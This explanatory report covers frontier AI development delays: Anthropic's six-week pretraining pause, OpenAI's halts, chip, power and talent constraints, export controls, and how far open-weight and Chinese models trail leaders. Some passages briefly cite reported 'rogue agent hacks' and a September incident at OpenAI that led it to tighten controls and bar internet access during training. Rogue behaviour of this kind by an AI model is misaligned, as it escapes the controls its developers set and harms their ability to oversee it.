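In late November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights (its trained parameters) and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

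*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six-week delay as a delay to a public release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's own paragraph, which is about pretraining. Amodei also mentioned delays to general releases and to the full internal deployment of one model, but the passages Johnson quotes give no durations for them.

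Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all progress stopped for that long, AI capabilities would fall 1.6 points behind Epoch's trend, but research has not stopped. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

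The two claims are compatible because Amodei is measuring the delay to one model, while Lifland is measuring the delay to a level of capability. The next model may well arrive six weeks late, but researchers can spend those weeks improving older models and testing new methods, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that a company following this rule throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would reach full automation of AI research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

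By these estimates, a repeated two-week wait slows development more than a single six-week pause in pretraining. This is plausible because the wait applies to every major new model and removes a tool that speeds up all other research. But the estimates have wide error bars, and Anthropic has committed only to an experiment.

### Weak models, chips and power

Technical delays are usually harder to document, because companies seldom announce that a model is worse than they had hoped. For example, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, from April to June and then to autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, but Meta never released Behemoth, which supports the report.

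Meta then went a year between Llama 4 and its next major model, Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. The company said publicly that it had spent nine months rebuilding its AI software from the ground up, so the rebuilding is well documented. How much delay this caused is less clear, since Meta might have needed most of a year to train a competitive model on the old software too.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had planned to launch a model called R2 around May 2025. In August, the Financial Times reported that training on Huawei's chips had failed repeatedly and that DeepSeek had gone back to training on Nvidia's. Another report attributed the delay to the chief executive's dissatisfaction with the model's performance. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and both could be true. The Financial Times also reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's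 chips. If so, government policy helped cause a delay that looks purely technical.

Elon Musk blamed power cuts for a delay of some weeks in training xAI's Grok 4.20 in early 2026. He was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to blame the power supply, since a weak model would be more embarrassing to report. He often misses his own dates. He moved the target for Grok 5 from the end of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, then missed that date too.

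Google announced Gemini Ultra on December 6, 2023 and released it 64 days later. Google said it was completing safety checks and refining the model, while The Information had reported problems with questions in languages other than English. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thinks Google fell behind again in 2026 and guesses that the cause was some mixture of internal politics and lack of focus, but he doesn't identify a delayed model.

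| Delay | What stopped | Length | Basis for the stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August 2026 | RL training; some internal use | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Company notice |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Release (some training also paused) | Up to about four weeks | Company statements |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use | Up to 11 days | Company statements |
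| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Release | About nine weeks until a comparable public model | Company statement |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier RL training | Several weeks | Company notice |
| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Chief executive's essay |
| Google, Gemini Ultra | Release | 64 days after announcement | Company statement; a differing press report |
| Meta, Behemoth | Release | Never released | Unnamed sources |
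| DeepSeek, R2 | Training and release | Months; no model of that name appeared | Unnamed sources |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Training | Some weeks | Musk's statement |

The lengths of these halts can't be added up to get the total delay, because OpenAI continued other research during its two halts and released GPT-6 Astra between them. No known US government action has stopped a frontier developer's training for even a day, while OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily stopped some of theirs.

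### How voluntary were the pauses?

The law can influence a pause even when it is described as voluntary. OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk, Fortune (2026) reports, and the company had found that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI hasn't said that the law affected its decision, but keeping the promise was also the safer choice under California's rules on safety frameworks. Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

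Developers may also slow down because they expect new rules. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the Astra delay. Officials had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 only weeks before, so OpenAI had reason to expect another request. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following the legislation it proposes. The essay came out less than a month after midterm elections gave the Democrats a House majority, and their leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the six weeks end at about the time the new Congress meets.

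Siegler lists several commercial explanations that cynics might offer, including a wish to shut out competitors, a need to cut spending before going public, and a shortage of computing power. There is some evidence of a shortage at OpenAI. In September, while Altman was discussing a coordinated slowdown with staff, heavy use of Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway.

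Companies also benefit from a reputation for caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings when they disclosed the summer pauses, and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Both also want industry-wide limits, which they can more easily ask for after slowing down themselves.

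But if Anthropic's summer pause had been for publicity, the company would have announced it sooner. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic considered its safeguards good enough to prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own reinforcement learning for several weeks, probably including the week of that report.

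### What evidence would separate the motives

The most useful record would be the training schedule from before the decision. The delay was real if Anthropic had booked chips and staff for a November run and then cancelled, but not if January was always the likely date. Records of chip use would show what replaced the cancelled work. Moving the chips to paying customers would suggest a shortage of computing power, though a company pausing for safety would also have good reason not to leave them idle.

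How a pause ends also helps identify its cause. A safety pause should end when the company has met its security targets, even if that takes longer than planned, while a pause caused by a chip shortage should end when new chips arrive. A company that pauses for fear of regulation should lose interest in pausing once a bill fails.

By these standards, OpenAI's September halt is the easiest to attribute. It came within days of a specific failure, and OpenAI resumed work after tightening its controls and barring internet access during frontier training. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, so the security problem was real. A chip shortage would not explain why OpenAI stopped using its best models internally right after the incident.

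Anthropic's six-week delay is much harder to judge, because no incident preceded it and the company has published neither its earlier schedule nor the security standard it wants to reach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes makes real short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, and at other times has to act because of circumstances that are not obvious. METR's employees inside the company may be able to find out and report which applies here, if Anthropic shows them the original schedule and lets them publish their findings.

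## How tightly do chips, power and researchers limit the pace?

Anthropic was short of computing power for at least part of 2026, whether or not that caused its six-week pause. According to *Anthropic CEO*, an article relaying a CNBC report, Dario Amodei told developers that the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth but grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter. Anthropic could not buy and install chips fast enough to keep up. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor SpaceX.

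A shortage of chips, power or researchers can slow a developer even if no regulator intervenes. But governments decide where chips may be sold, how soon a data centre gets its permits and which researchers may enter the country, so regulation is partly responsible for some shortages.

### Three uses for the same chips

A frontier developer needs chips for experiments, for the final training run and for serving customers. Experiments take the largest share of computing budgets, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Smaller Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

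Chip shortages can slow development in a way that release dates don't show. If demand jumps, a company can turn some customers away, as OpenAI did in September when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan. It can instead move chips from research to serving customers, in which case the current model still launches on time but researchers test fewer ideas for the next one.

More efficient software does not fully remove the need for chips. Epoch AI notes that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that work better the more computing power a developer uses. If so, a company with few chips would benefit less from those changes.

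### How fast the supply is growing

Analysts often measure a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI found that the largest AI data centre had a capacity of about 80,000 in August 2024, and that the record has since doubled every seven months, or grown about 10% a month.

Yearly capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI. The leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI chips, so by taking a larger share they can still increase their supply faster than total production grows. Within a few years, they may have to wait for the industry to make more chips.

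*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay that slower growth in computing power would cause. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In the paper's model, better algorithms come only from experiment compute. If *A* is the quality of algorithms and *E* is experiment compute, then d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find and λ reflects the return on more experiments. Over time, *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. Training compute grows at a similar rate, so growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in computing power, and halving the second halves the first.

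OpenAI forecasts that its spending growth will slow from about 2028. Under this rule, that slowdown would push the arrival of models that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate back from 2029 to 2033, a far longer delay than any review has caused.

The evidence for the rule is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that it fit reasonably well, though the trend levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They also assume that extra research labour makes no difference. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the data behind the rule. Unless growth in developers' computing power has sped up just as much, something else is now contributing.

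### Electricity in America, chips in China

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) projects that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, compared with just over 24 in China. The Chinese figure is less certain, because published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. The paper also reports that builders in China can complete a 100-megawatt site in 12 months.

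American companies often have chips before they have the electricity to run them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that power was his biggest problem and that he had chips in stock he could not plug in. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the utility Dominion said in 2024 that a large new site might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Many developers therefore build their own gas plants, but manufacturers of large turbines also have long backlogs.

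China is limited more by chips than by power. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap with the United States. But electricity is of little use without chips to run on it. Power is the tighter limit in the United States, so faster power permits would help an American developer more than a Chinese one.

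### Permits and local moratoria

The law causes some of the wait for electricity. Under the US Clean Air Act, an authority has up to a year to decide on a complete application to build a major source of air pollution, which can include a data centre's own gas plant. Developers can prepare the site while they wait for the decision, but may not start building the plant.

Colossus 1 shows how a company can avoid most of this wait. Its owner, then called xAI, said it built the first stage in 122 days, inside an existing factory in Memphis. It ran gas turbines there for about a year before the county approved 15 of them in July 2025. The company argued that temporary turbines needed no permit, while environmental groups called them illegal. Permitting hardly delayed the site, though people living nearby breathed the turbines' exhaust before officials had approved it.

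A moratorium stops new projects in one place for a fixed time. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban on new data centres in August 2025, and some counties in Georgia imposed pauses of three to six months. Singapore stopped approving data centres from 2019 until early 2022. Between May 2024 and March 2025, local opposition blocked American projects worth $18 billion and delayed projects worth $46 billion, according to the tracking project Data Center Watch.

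Those sums are large, but a developer can usually build elsewhere. When Singapore stopped approving sites, much of the demand moved to Malaysia. A moratorium therefore delays a company only by the time it needs to find and prepare another site. A moratorium would matter much more if it blocked the site planned for the next big training run, because a developer a year behind the growth trend for the largest sites would have less than a third of its planned capacity.

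### Export controls

The US ban on selling the best AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China is the regulation with the clearest effect on computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the number of chips in one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could handle, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales.

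The Horinger data centre is estimated to have about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. The world's largest site at the time had reached Horinger's present size by August 2024, 27 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

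In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) report that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips would deliver less computing power per unit of memory. Software is another problem. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and SemiAnalysis attributes the delay of DeepSeek's next model to its use of Huawei chips.

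The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the export controls, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By that estimate, the controls deny China computing power equal to two to three years of its own production.

Chinese models trail the frontier by less than the two or three years that CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) forecast for developers without access to better chips. The forecast assumed fully effective controls, but Chinese companies smuggled chips, rented them abroad and trained on the outputs of American models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Washington and the American developers acted against all three practices in November, and puts the resulting American lead at nine months, up from three to six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s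 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit. If they are right, the new measures will set Chinese developers back three to six months.

| Rule | Time it can add | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| US air permit for a large gas plant | Up to a year after a complete application | The plant, and the chips that depend on it |
| Local moratorium | Three months to a year in US examples; over two years in Singapore | New data centres in that place |
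| Chip export controls | Part of a 27-month gap in the size of the largest sites; perhaps three to six more months of capability lag from the latest measures | Chinese developers |

### Pay, hiring and visas

Skilled researchers also seem to be scarce, judging by their salaries. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, while DeepSeek pays junior researchers between $100,000 and $200,000. Adjusted for lower prices in China, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI thinks pay is part of the reason.

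When one developer hires from another, the field gains no researchers. Researchers can move quickly in California, where courts do not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff from working for rivals for up to a year.

Meta's hiring in 2025 is the best test of what money can achieve. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI group. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, offering some of them packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. In October it cut about 600 jobs in the same part of the company. The group's first major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about ten months after the hiring began.

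Meta also rebuilt its AI software during those ten months, so the new staff may have caused some of the delay as well as ending it. By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest scores on Epoch's index. Meta had plenty of money and chips, and hiring star researchers may have made it a serious developer again, but it did not take the lead within a year and a half.

Visas can delay a hire by more than a year. The main US visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, has a yearly cap and a lottery, with registration in March and a start date in October. A foreign researcher who gets a job offer in April may therefore wait 18 months, or longer after losing the lottery. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 payment for many new applications, under a rule initially set to last a year. That is less than four months of a junior researcher's pay at OpenAI, but it could stop a university or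 a start-up from hiring. Well-known researchers can often use the O-1 visa instead, which has no cap and can be decided within 15 working days for an extra fee. Immigration rules probably affect the supply of future researchers more than the staffing of the next model.

### AI is changing what counts as research labour

A shortage of researchers limits the pace less if AI can do their work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributes most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, though METR thinks other factors influenced the first months of the acceleration.

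Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR credits AI with too much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but his argument is about the compute used for experiments. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to double the compute for testing them. His formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow equally, labour gets 55% of the credit, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%.

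One Anthropic researcher's comment supports this view. Tadepalli quotes the researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written digest of his post. But Tadepalli assumes Anthropic could buy more computing power at a steady price, and Amodei's account of early 2026 suggests it could not. If extra chips were hard to get, the company probably added fewer than the formula implies, and AI deserves more of the credit. METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

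The disagreement matters for Anthropic's safety rules. One of their thresholds applies when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI rather than extra computing power is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, concludes from its results that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If Tadepalli is right, it is harder to judge whether the second condition is met.

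Anthropic's figures for individual productivity are higher still. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers wrote eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. In Tadepalli's formula, four times the labour with the same chips gives 2.1 times the progress, close to METR's estimate.

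That match may be a coincidence. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it is very unlikely that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings. Producing four times as much on some projects is a weaker claim. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, though they were using much weaker models.

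AI may also reduce the number of chips that research needs. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. In each of eight open-ended research tasks, the model designed an experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to plan the next one. The models were compared with the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less experiment compute than the experts to reach the same score, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much.

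At the growth rate of the largest data centres, a 2.3-fold saving equals about eight months of growth. The 95% interval for the saving is 1.15 to 4.37, so the true value could be anywhere from six weeks to 15 months. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the models' final scores have not accelerated similarly. The models seem to reach a good result sooner without getting much further, so the saving may be smaller on problems where nobody yet knows what a good result looks like.

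### Can researchers replace chips?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, σ is the percentage by which a company will want to raise its computing power per researcher. If σ is zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If σ is above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

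The difference matters if AI greatly increases research labour. The table shows the effect of ten times as much labour with the same number of chips, using the 55% weight for labour from Tadepalli's formula.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with ten times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times |
| 2.58 | 5.1 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 company-years of spending by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model gave 2.58, which means researchers can replace chips fairly easily. The other gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero.

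The two versions give different results because they measure computing power differently. The first counts raw calculations, which became much cheaper relative to salaries. Companies responded by using far more of them per researcher, which looks like substituting computing power for researchers. The second counts experiments close to the size of the best current model. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though calculations became cheaper. Companies still spent a rising share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that their researchers could not do without them.

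Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They describe their results as similar in every check, but when they calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the level at which researchers and chips count as substitutes.

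How tightly chips, power and researchers limit the pace probably depends on the kind of research. Careful thought can make up for a lack of chips when a team can test its idea on a small model, but not when the idea works only at full size. Human researchers could also remain a limit for some time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. Cheaper AI helps with the other tasks, but the human ones hold up the rest until AI becomes capable enough to do them.

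### A month of chips compared with a month of review

Tadepalli's formula can convert these limits into days of progress gained or lost over a year, the same unit used for reviews. The calculation assumes that all progress follows research output. It also assumes that a developer's computing power grows 10% a month, as it does at the largest sites, so getting every chip a month earlier means having about 10% more chips all year.

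In the second column of results, AI agents do three quarters of the research, as OpenAI's figures suggest. The agents run on chips, so in that case more chips also mean more research labour.

| Change | If humans do all the research | If AI agents do three quarters of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more human researchers | 20 days gained | 5 days gained |
| Every chip a month earlier | 17 days gained | 33 days gained |
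| 30-day review during which work continues | No development time lost | No development time lost |
| 30-day review that stops work on every four-month cycle | 73 days lost | 73 days lost |

On Epoch's trend, the index rises about 1.3 points in 33 days. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, in which only computing power matters, a month of compute growth yields a month of progress, close to the 33 days in the table.

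Late chips slow development more than review does if the developer keeps working during the review. A review that stops work slows development much more than either shortage in the table. If humans did all the research, a developer would need 50% more researchers, or five extra months of growth in experiment compute, to make up for such a review. No frontier developer is known to have faced one on every cycle.

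## How have following developers matched frontier models?

Following developers have usually matched the leaders' public models within three to eight months, often with much less computing power. They save time mainly by copying, because a method takes less work to develop once someone else has shown that it works. Lighter regulation explains little of their progress so far.

### How researchers measure the lag

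Researchers usually estimate a follower's lag by taking its score and working out how long ago the leader had the same one. Epoch AI did this for each day from 2023 to about the end of 2025, comparing the best Chinese model with the best American one and treating scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as equal. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and it never fell below four months.

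Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or about 8 index points, between January and May 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this comparison covers largely the same companies as the one between Chinese and American models. The four-month figure comes from a lenient test, in which Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted a follower as level with an older leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the follower must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

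Other tests mostly give longer lags. CAISI used benchmarks from five fields and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual test about assembling furniture.

In cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), though *The Epoch Brief* warns that some scores come from only a few tests. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four months on short tasks and almost seven on simulated network attacks. The institute had measured a lag of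 six to ten months through most of 2025.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, for December 3, 2026. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another scale that combines benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day each day until a follower releases something better. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

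### Why the true lag is probably longer

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks this is plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, its 93-day gap would become about six months. Private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat, though, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version.

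Leading developers also have strong models for months before the public does. According to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, 105 days later, on June 9. A follower that matched Fable 5 four months after its release would therefore be about seven and a half months behind what Anthropic had internally.

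Followers also hold back finished models before release, but probably for less time. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month to followers' true lag. But long waits before release are not new. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it.

Leaders also can't use past lags to predict how long their present advantage will last. In July, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and predicted that a Chinese model would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That date now looks too late. By early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1, which is probably stronger than Mythos Preview, although Raschka measured this on a different index.

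### Inventing, reproducing and distilling

Many followers have far fewer chips than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to an April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. The analysis covers three ways to make up for this: inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides become twice as efficient.

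Epoch doubts that poorer companies have an advantage in invention. A shortage of chips does push a company to take risks on efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced several. But richer companies can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. OpenAI and Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as well as the first reasoning models.

Reproducing an advance is faster than making it first. Once a developer shows that something is possible, others know that their own efforts are likely to succeed, even if they have few details. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team had built a rival using roughly half the computing power. It scored 80% on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%.

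Even a follower that learned every secret on launch day would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The leaders can also copy from the followers, and more easily when the followers publish their models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI have spent heavily on experiments, which suggests that copying has not spared them most of the research.

Distillation is the most promising of the three for a company with few chips. In the strict sense, it means training a small model to imitate the full range of probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to possible answers. In practice, companies usually collect the teacher's written answers and train on those. DeepSeek did this with its own model R1, using about 800,000 examples to improve several smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. Epoch AI gives the results on a maths competition (AIME), a broader set of maths problems (MATH) and graduate-level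 science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

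The smallest model distilled from R1 reaches 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, so distillation can look far more effective on one benchmark than on another. Epoch estimates that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but calls the evidence patchy. Part of that evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Its developers also used other techniques, so the reduction due to distillation is probably smaller.

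A follower must also build reinforcement learning tasks and run the training itself, because reasoning well in many settings typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap in computing power several-fold but doesn't close it, and that the other two routes help less. It allows for exceptions after a big breakthrough in method.

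### DeepSeek-R1: the exception

DeepSeek-R1 is the best example of such an exception. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and the full version that December. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

In DeepSeek's published results, R1 matched the full o1 in maths (79.8% against 79.2% on AIME) but trailed it on GPQA (71.5% against 75.7%). The length of the lag depends on the test. Raschka puts it at 130 days, from the o1 preview to R1. On the benchmarks chosen by Cloutier and colleagues, DeepSeek did not match the preview until its May 2025 update, eight and a half months after the preview came out.

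OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and published little about its training, so DeepSeek had to work out much of the method for itself. It found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was enough to produce long, careful reasoning. Other companies may have been faster; Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

Chinese developers took longer to match the next step, OpenAI's o3. It was released in April 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 became the first Chinese model to pass it on Epoch AI's scores nine months later. Reasoning was a large one-time gain that followers could copy with few resources, and o3 built on it with more training. This fits Epoch's view that followers can sometimes overcome a tenfold disadvantage but can't rely on doing so.

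Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about followers. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models matched the first leading model of each era in about half the time it took in the era before. Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents, kept its lead over open models for 4.8 months. But three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which model starts each one. If GPT-5.2 starts the agent era instead, they find a lead of six months.

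### Kimi K3: a few weeks behind, or six months?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, a week after the public launch of GPT-5.6. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that covers what users see. In a broader ranking it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*

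Moonshot chose a favourable set of tests. Of the 35 benchmarks it published results on, scaling01 counts 24 that measure vision or agent tasks, and none that measure cyber skills or the handling of very long texts. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag behind frontier models vary. scaling01 puts it at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the main Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short coding tasks. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks it was at least four months and most likely six, and calls the model "somewhat distilled". He adds that Moonshot reported every score at maximum effort, which typically uses far more text than Fable or Sol use in similar tests.

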